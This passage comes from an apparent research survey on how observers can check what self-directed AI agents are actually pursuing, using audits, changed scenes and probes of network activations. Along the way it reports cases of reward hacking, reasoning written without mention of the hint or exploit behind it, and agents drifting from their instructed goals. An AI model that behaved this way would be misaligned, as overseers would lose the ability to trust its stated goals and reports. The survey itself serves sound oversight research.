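$$\text{ALP}(g)=\lvert C_{\theta_t}(g)-C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\rvert$$

The agent selects goals in proportion to this quantity. At first it draws all its goals at random, and the share of random draws falls to 20% over training.

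Under this rule, the agent selects a goal because its estimated success rate on that goal is changing. The rule uses the absolute value of the change, so a decline counts as much as an improvement. The agent may therefore practice "grow lion" because it is learning the skill or because it is forgetting it. Once its success rate settles, the goal mostly disappears from the log. Because one selection in five remains random, about 16% of the agent's goals ($0.2 \times 0.8$) are still impossible at the end of training.

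Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made groups of goals to reach at least 90% success on every kind of possible goal. For goals outside its training set, its predictions of success were off by an average of 0.01 for grasping, 0.05 for growing plants and 0.30 for growing carnivores, the rarest and hardest goals. An observer with both the goal labels and these predictions could tell which goals the agent was likely to achieve, which was not possible from IMAGINE's labels.

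However, the estimates are only as reliable as the success check. In Little-Zoo, the check is a program with access to the true state of a world without chance events. If a check accepted a shortcut, the estimator would learn to predict acceptance instead of success, and a high estimate would make a false label look more trustworthy. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing from their small experiments to real-world open-ended learning.

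### Are goals in plain English a safeguard?

Some philosophers consider it a major advantage that language-model agents keep their goals as text. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, defines a language agent as a language model combined with files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. A program adds observations to the files and has the model make plans from them. In Smallville, a simulated town of such agents, one called Sam Moore began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading his neighbors to vote for him. Anyone with access to his files could have read that goal in the morning.

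They argue that this solves problems with reinforcement learning. In one earlier experiment, an agent was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. They think a language agent would avoid this mistake because it gets the instruction in words and can tell flipping a brick from stacking it. Nor would it collect useless keys like the agent that learned to open chests, because a language model can tell that keys are only a means of opening them. They conclude that language agents make a catastrophic loss of control over AI much less likely. In two illustrative calculations, an earlier estimate of about 10% falls to 0.05% and 1.9%.

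Their examples mostly concern goals that people give to an agent, but people can read self-written goals just as well. The claim that the text steers behavior is harder to extend to self-written goals. The robots that kept carrying out their old instruction show that a policy can receive a goal in English without following it. Unlike those robots, a language agent writes a plan before it acts. That helps if the plan controls the actions, but the plan is also text, and the agent may not follow it either.

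A reader of an online version of the argument raised the more basic objection that words inside a program need not have their ordinary meaning. The reader's example was BabyAGI, an early language agent that keeps a list of tasks. A programmer could make it store the opposite of each task and reverse it again on retrieval. The agent would behave as before, but its list would contain "do not write a poem" whenever it was about to write one.

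The philosophers replied that the stored sentences don't have to mean what they would in ordinary English. They argued that each agent's architecture determines how those sentences translate into what the agent is set to do, and that people can work out the translation. In the BabyAGI example, anyone who reads the code will find the reversal and can read the list correctly.

This resolves the example, where a line of code changes the goal's meaning, but in a trained agent the change can happen inside the network. MAGELLAN's program passes "grow lion" to the policy, but only the learned weights determine what the policy does with it. IMAGINE's check had learned that "dog" meant roughly "none of the other types", which nobody could have found by reading the program. Finding such changes requires experiments, such as swapping labels or moving objects, which readable goals were supposed to make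 unnecessary.

The translation also has to be simple. Someone could make a table of what an agent does under each sentence even if the agent ignores its labels, but the table would not make the sentences more informative. Pretrained language models learned English from people's writing, so they probably do better here than agents that learn words from scratch. The flaws in Nachkov and colleagues' agent fit this view, because its tasks meant what they appeared to mean and the problems were in how it chose and remembered them.

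Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether the underlying model might have its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. They think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, its weights don't change while the agent runs, and it would have to store any long-term plan in a memory that people can read.

Newer agents don't meet all of these conditions. Szeider tells the model in its system prompt that it is an autonomous agent and explains how its cycles work. Nachkov and colleagues' agent can open its own source code, although it failed to recognize the code as its own. MAGELLAN changes its weights while it practices. The point about readable memory still holds for agents that rely on written notes, as long as someone reads the notes.

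### Does written reasoning show what drives the answer?

A language agent's plans can explain its behavior only if the reasoning it writes reflects what leads to its decisions. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, using questions that people had set. They added hints to the prompt, for example that the user thought the answer was (B). The models sometimes changed their answer to fit the hint and wrote a plausible argument for it that didn't mention the hint.

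Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't find this very worrying. They say that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't give wrong answers or wrong reasoning when they tried similar hints.

The first reason is doubtful for agents that write their own goals, because their context fills up with their own earlier text. A saved note that a program "works well" could sway the agent's next judgment much as a user's hint does. Even a neutral prompt can contain a bias, as the order of the potions shows. The test of GPT-4 also doesn't show whether the model's reasoning would mention an influence that did sway it, because a model that isn't swayed by a hint has no influence to report.

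Thaman's newer benchmark also used tasks that people set. In about 28% of the episodes with an exploit, the written reasoning included no explicit rationale for it.

There is some evidence that models have useful information about themselves. Szeider cites a study by Binder and colleagues in which language models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on records of that behavior. Models can have this advantage and still make frequent mistakes, like the Gemini agent's wrong prediction of its next action.

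Another experiment by Szeider shows how much a self-report can depend on the model that produces it. After the tenth cycle, he had each of the six models continue each agent's history and rate how much conscious experience it had, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 gave an average of 1.0 for the histories it had produced itself, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same histories presented as its own, gave 7.3. Szeider doesn't claim that any of the models is conscious. The result suggests that a saved self-description, such as a goal label, doesn't determine how the next model will interpret it.

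### When the goal stays the same but the behavior changes

An agent can also start out following its goal and gradually stop. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents departed from the goal in their instructions when the environment offered competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to an end. The runs filled contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). All of the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long time and under pressure to abandon their goal, although some resisted much better than others. The study also found evidence that one cause of drift is that agents become more likely to continue patterns in the text as the context grows.

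Newer models resist this pressure better, but they can pick up drift from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly kept to the goal, even under pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many adopted the drift instead of correcting it. How well a model followed the order of priority among its instructions was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift.

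People set the goals in both studies, so neither measures drift from a goal the agent wrote for itself. But agents with self-written goals often work in the conditions where these problems appeared. Nachkov and colleagues' agent starts each run with notes from earlier runs, and Szeider's agents start each cycle with their previous messages and thoughts. If an early run strays from its stated purpose, a later run may follow its example. The same could happen when a developer replaces the underlying model but keeps the notes.

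These findings also complicate the reply about translation. A fixed translation from sentences to behavior would let an observer read a goal once and rely on it for the rest of the run. But if the agent's own record gradually outweighs the goal, "maximize profits" has a different effect late in a long run than at the start, and the observer would need to know what else is in the context.

Drift from a self-written goal is also harder to define, because an agent that chose its own goal can reasonably choose another, whereas an agent that works for a hedge fund has no authority to decide that profits no longer matter. When the o3 agent moved from a knowledge base about ants to a new algorithm, it may have abandoned its goal, refined it or found a better one. An observer could at least check whether the agent announced a new goal before its behavior changed. If the old goal remains in its notes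 while it does something else, the written goal is out of date, whatever the reason for the change.

### Sampling a goal and being curious about it

Self-written goals often seem to express curiosity, as when an agent writes that it wants to find out how ants choose a path. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents have no such curiosity. While an agent runs, its language model is a fixed function from the context to probabilities for the next token, so new observations change only the input. Sampling more varied outputs therefore produces different actions but doesn't improve the agent's model of its environment.

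They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves these predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned after the text leaves its context. In open-ended settings, it also has to decide for itself what to investigate. They don't rule out that a pretrained model could do some of this internally, but say that nobody has demonstrated it.

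A model's answers become more accurate as relevant observations build up in its context, which looks like learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the conditions about predicting and improving, but object that the agent doesn't choose its actions in order to learn and that the improvement is lost when the context runs out. MAGELLAN comes closer, since it selects goals by its own learning progress and keeps what it learns in its weights. But it learns only between attempts, and the researchers supplied its list of goals.

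The behavior of agents that people tell to explore fits this argument. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, placed agents in three text environments without a task, and asked them to gather as much useful information as they could in up to 100 steps. They listed $M$ checkpoints for each environment, such as locations, objects and states that a competent explorer should find, and measured the share that the agent's episode $\tau$ covered:

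$$\text{ECC}(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[c_i\in\tau]$$

Agents trained to complete tasks often stopped early, covered only a small part of the environment or kept returning to a few familiar states. When Ye and colleagues used the coverage score as a reward during part of training, the agents explored more and also became better at later tasks. Training can therefore change how well an agent's behavior matches the word "explore", and the fact that an agent writes that word is weak evidence that it will explore thoroughly.

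The lack of curiosity matters less for many other labels, because why an agent writes a goal is a separate question from whether it pursues it. Nachkov and colleagues' agent may have chosen to write a prime number checker only because such exercises are common in its training data. It could still be pursuing that goal, in Ward and colleagues' sense, if it writes the code in order to get a working checker and would not write it if a checker were certain to appear anyway. The training-data explanation is a reason to doubt that the agent finds prime numbers interesting, but not to doubt that it will write a program about them.

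A goal like "find out how ants choose a path" is different, because pursuing it means acting in order to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a two-part test for this. When several actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative ones, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove the internal signal that rewards learning. A pretrained model has no such separate signal to remove, so only the first part of the test is practical for most of today's agents.

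## How can an observer find out what a policy is pursuing?

An observer can check a goal label by judging the episodes recorded under it, testing which goal best explains the behavior, or looking for the goal inside the policy's network. Judging episodes can establish an outcome match, but evidence of a pursuit match has to come from changing the scene or examining the network.

### Auditing episodes

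In an audit, a judge who had no part in training decides whether the labels on a sample of episodes are true. The main sample should come from the episodes that the log lists as successes, because a reader of the log wants to know how many of those are real. A second sample, from rejected episodes, shows how many successes the check missed.

The judge has to differ from the success check. If the check audited itself, it would confirm every episode it had accepted, and the audit would find no false positives however many there were. A different language model is better, but it may make the same mistakes, so it helps more to give the judge evidence that the check didn't use. In NetHack, a person who looked only at the last screen would have accepted the hallucinated Oracle, as the check did, but a program that read the monster's true type from the game's memory would have rejected it. For vague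 labels such as "waste food", a second judge is useful because disagreement between the judges helps separate false labels from labels without an agreed meaning.

The size of the sample determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose the judge finds no false labels in $n$ episodes. If the true share of false labels is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

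$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this estimate to surgeons for $n$ above 30, as a reminder that a run of operations without complications doesn't make the risk zero. The limit rises by more than half if the judge finds one error.

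| Episodes judged | Estimate $3/n$ | Exact limit with no errors | Exact limit with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and that the error rate stays constant, but both assumptions often fail. LMA3 replays the same commands in an identical kitchen, so thirty replays of one label amount to a single trial. An agent that is still learning may find a shortcut during the audit, which would change its error rate. The observer should therefore freeze the policy before auditing it, and repeat the audit after further training.

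One random sample from the whole log can also miss a kind of goal whose labels are always false. Suppose labels that involve counting make up 1% of the log, and all of them are false. A random sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing none of them. The observer can avoid this by sampling each kind of label separately. With 20 kinds and 30 episodes of each, the judge reads 600 episodes, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each. If the judge finds no false labels of a given kind, the error rate for that kind is probably below about 10%.

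An audit like this couldn't cover every label. LMA3 had about 9,000 labels, so 30 episodes for each would take 270,000 episodes, and the agent ran only 10,000. Grouping labels makes the audit feasible but assumes that the labels in a group are about equally reliable. New and rare labels need their own group because the agent has probably practiced them least, so false positives are likely to make up more of the accepted attempts at them.

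Even a perfect audit can't establish what the policy was pursuing. The CoinRun agent's training episodes would all have passed one.

### Working backward from behavior to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for a reward function that explains it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions under which an observed policy $\pi$ is optimal. A reward function belongs to this set if no other action is ever better than the one the policy takes:

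$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^{\pi}(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. The set is never empty, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell proposed the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This convention is reasonable, but the behavior gives no evidence that the chosen function is the right one.

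Suppose an agent has always practiced "put the knife in the drawer" with the knife at the left end of the counter and a spoon at the right end. It may have learned to put away the knife, or to put away whatever is on the left.

| Scene | If it pursues "knife in the drawer" | If it pursues "left-hand object in the drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Knife left, spoon right (training) | Takes the knife | Takes the knife |
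| Knife left, spoon removed | Takes the knife | Takes the knife |
| Spoon left, knife right | Takes the knife | Takes the spoon |

Suppose an agent trains with a knife and a spoon that are always in the same places, and it usually puts away the knife. Its goal could be to put away the knife or to put away whatever is in the knife's usual place. Removing the spoon doesn't help an observer tell which, because both goals still predict that the agent will take the knife. Swapping the objects does help, because the goals then predict different actions. If the agent acts on its goal in 90% of episodes and takes the other object in the rest, a thousand training episodes favor neither goal, but one swapped episode in which it takes the knife favors the knife goal by nine to one, and two favor it by 81 to one. The observer still has to think of the right alternatives. An agent that puts away the longer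 object would also take the knife in all three scenes, and the observer would need a spoon longer than the knife to detect this.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between reward functions remain hidden even with unlimited data. They assume a finite environment that the observer knows, and an agent whose way of turning rewards into actions is also known. One kind of difference, potential shaping, adds a term that depends on a number $\Phi$ assigned to each state:

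$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal policies in every environment. $R'$ could add reward when the agent approaches the knife and subtract it when the agent moves away. An observer who inferred $R'$ might conclude that the agent likes being near knives, but would still predict its behavior correctly.

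Differences in the reward for events that cannot happen in the observed environment matter more for prediction. Observation does not constrain these rewards at all. If the knife can never lie on the right, lifting it from the right could have any reward, and the difference shows up only when someone puts the knife there.

Several results show that an observer can learn more about an agent's rewards by changing its environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent with two rewarding states, $x$ and $y$. Further observation shows that the agent prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11 steps away. If each state gives its reward on arrival and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward for $y$ must be at least $0.9^{7}$, or about 48%, of the reward for $x$. An experimenter who can freely design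 the environment's dynamics can keep narrowing this range, and the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch obtained a similar result for agents whose objective also rewards some randomness in their actions. The observer has to watch such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires at least two agents with the same reward in environments that differ enough. All these results assume that the reward stays the same while the environment changes. For a policy, the label has to produce the same goal in each scene, and whether it does is part of what the observer wants to find out.

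### What if the agent isn't competent?

Most of these methods assume that the agent acts optimally or makes random mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy but neither $p$ nor $R$. Any reward function can then be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy.

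An agent that always puts the knife in the drawer may want it there and plan well, or it may want the knife anywhere else and always choose the worst action. Both explanations also fit whatever the agent does in a new scene. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because the second explanation is about as complex as the first. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Their conclusions about simplicity depend on measuring it in a "reasonable" computer language, a term with no accepted definition.

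To infer a person's preferences from behavior, an observer has to make an assumption about the person's rationality that observation can't supply. With a trained policy, the observer at least knows how the behavior arose. If a check rewarded the agent when knives were in drawers, and its success rate rose, it is hard to believe that the agent was trying to keep knives out of drawers and always failing. But the observer can't tell from the training history whether the agent fails in a new scene because it has a different goal or because it lacks skill.

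Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked what an observer could predict about a highly competent agent in an unfamiliar environment. They assume that the agent chooses the best action according to an internal model of the world, that this model predicts the effects of its actions correctly in the training environment, and that the observer can see the utility it maximizes. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, $d_1$ and $d_0$, in a new environment where a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at $z$. Let $\Delta$ be how much more utility the agent expects from $d_1$ than from $d_0$. In the simplest case, the training data imply only that

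$$\Delta \;\ge\; P_{d_1}(z,\ \text{success}) + P_{d_0}(z,\ \text{failure}) - 1$$

The first term is the share of patients on $d_1$ whose blood pressure was $z$ and whose treatment worked. The second is the share on $d_0$ whose blood pressure was $z$ and whose treatment failed. In the example these are 0.4 and 0.2, so $\Delta$ could be as low as $-0.4$. If the treatments are exchanged, the same calculation shows that $\Delta$ could be as high as 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment the agent would choose.

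The bound becomes useful when the new situation was already common in training. If 90% of patients had blood pressure $z$, and $d_1$ worked for 95% of them while $d_0$ failed for 95% of them, then $\Delta$ would be at least 0.71 and the agent would have to prefer $d_1$. Observing the agent in several environments also tightens the bounds. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

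The assumption about utility is the most doubtful one for goal labels, because the observer knows the label and the check, but the policy may have learned a proxy for them. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the visible goal can infer nothing from the training data about the agent's choices in a new environment. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the visible goal is, the lower limit in the example falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$. These are worst-case limits on what an observer can prove from existing records. They don't apply to an observer who can build the new scene and watch the agent act in it.

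### Adding a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model moved through a grid described in text toward a goal square specified in the prompt. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, so the model, unlike the CoinRun agent, was not relying on a familiar direction.

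The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The agent's success rate barely changed, and it still reached the goal in 98.9% of episodes. But it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over the key, the agent chose that route 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square" correctly described the agent's goal, but it left out the key's influence on the agent's route.

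In tests like these, an agent's mistakes can come from a lack of skill rather than a different goal. On the most maze-like grids, only 66.6% of the agent's moves were optimal, so a wrong turn there is weak evidence about its goal. An observer should first check that the agent can do the task in the changed scene, and compare the result with a matched scene that lacks the distraction, as Arghal and colleagues did for the two routes.

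*IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to trained language models. It reconstructs the objective that a model learned from human feedback, then searches the recovered reward for features that correspond to reward hacking. Other rewards could fit the same behavior, so such a feature is best treated as a hypothesis to test with new prompts.

### Finding the cheese in a maze-solving network

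A neural network policy computes its actions through many intermediate numbers, called activations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal among these numbers. They studied one of the networks that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the upper right corner.

They first looked at the agent's behavior in about 5,000 mazes where it reached a square at which the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. It went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance between the cheese, the corner and that square predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. So the policy pursued either goal depending on the layout, and neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" would be a correct label on its own.

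The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at the grids, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The same-place case is a control, since any replacement might disturb the network. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's location.

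In one experiment, the researchers set one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect by averaging the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to the target, which gave 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they didn't find. They couldn't steer the agent everywhere, and the edits worked less well for targets far from its usual route to the corner.

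The agent changed its path when its internal record of the cheese's location changed, which is strong evidence that it was pursuing the cheese. The results also show that a goal can be only partly present. Subtracting the activity that the cheese normally causes made the agent less likely to seek it, but adding more of that activity had no effect.

### Decoding goals from language models

With larger networks, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts something from the activations. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of the cells correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1% in the grid size where the hidden-layer probe did best. The hidden-layer probe usually marked the goal's true cell as the goal, but it also marked neighboring cells. Its single best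 guess was on average less than two steps from the true cell, even in the largest grids.

The decoded maps can help distinguish a lack of skill from a different goal. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves in the real grid would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded map. In these cases, the agent may have been heading for the goal square with an inaccurate map. But a map with a randomly misplaced goal would also make some wrong moves look right, so not all of the 57.9% should count as evidence of this.

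The researchers also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves at once. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, but it predicted all of the first five correctly only 7.3% of the time. The researchers varied the decoder's size to check that it wasn't solving the maze itself. If it had been, a larger decoder should have done consistently better, but the four-layer decoder did no better than the two-layer one.

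A probe can decode information that the network never uses. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer at the positions their probes read, the agent's actions didn't change. Replacing them had an effect only when done across all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines the difference between what a probe can read and what drives behavior in a language model instructed to answer falsely.

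Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, two to four steps to program, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier text, whose combined output represented the next step. They took this output three tokens before the code for a step began, inserted it into a separate run of the model, and asked what operation was taking place. The model's answer fit the upcoming code more than 90% of the time. Another language model judged the answers and gave credit for partial matches, so fewer than 90% may have been complete descriptions.

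The researchers then transplanted the output into a program in a different language. The model wrote code for the transplanted step up to 96% of the time, using different syntax to do the same thing. As with the change of scene in the kitchen, the goal stayed fixed while the actions needed to achieve it changed.

As it writes, the model seems to repeatedly reread the list of steps and compare it with the code so far. They found that it doesn't carry its goal along. When they changed what a broader set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to the other step about 94% of the time. Transferring its record of progress worked 57% of the time, but the same change to randomly chosen heads worked only about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that a written goal kept in an agent's context can continue to steer its behavior after it starts to act.

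The method is much less accurate outside programming tasks. On 39 simple tasks in which the model had to infer a rule from examples, the method's answers named the right rule 36.2% of the time, with accuracy above 80% for rules such as antonyms and below 20% for translation into Spanish. In chat, the answers didn't always match what the model went on to write. The programming results also depend on the prompt listing the steps, so the method only had to identify which one came next.

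*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer to finding an unwritten goal. The researchers trained a model on recordings of goal-directed behavior in a grid. The recordings left out the subgoals, but linear probes could still recover them from the model's activations. However, the researchers knew the subgoals and could use them to train the probes, while an observer of an autotelic agent has no known subgoals to use. Training a probe on the agent's own labels would be circular, because a goal-conditioned policy receives the label as an input, so the probe could succeed by detecting the words even if the policy ignored them.

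### Choosing a method

| Method | Outcome match | Pursuit match | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing episodes | Yes, within a known margin of error | No | An independent judge and enough episodes of each kind |
| Changing the scene | Only in the scenes tested | Yes, between goals that the observer thought to compare | Control over the environment and a policy skilled enough to succeed there |
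| Reading the network | No | Yes, if editing the activity redirects the behavior | Access to the network and some idea of what to look for |

People have audited systems that generate their own goals, as in the LMA3 and OMNI-EPIC studies. There is less evidence about what those systems pursue. IMAGINE used control groups to show that invented labels affected behavior, but it compared groups of agents and didn't test what one agent pursued under a given label. In the maze, grid and coding studies, people set the goals.

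The right method also depends on the agent. Outside observers usually can't inspect the network of an agent built on a commercial model, so they have to rely on audits and changed scenes. LMA3's policy is easy to read because each entry in its dictionary is a plain list of commands.
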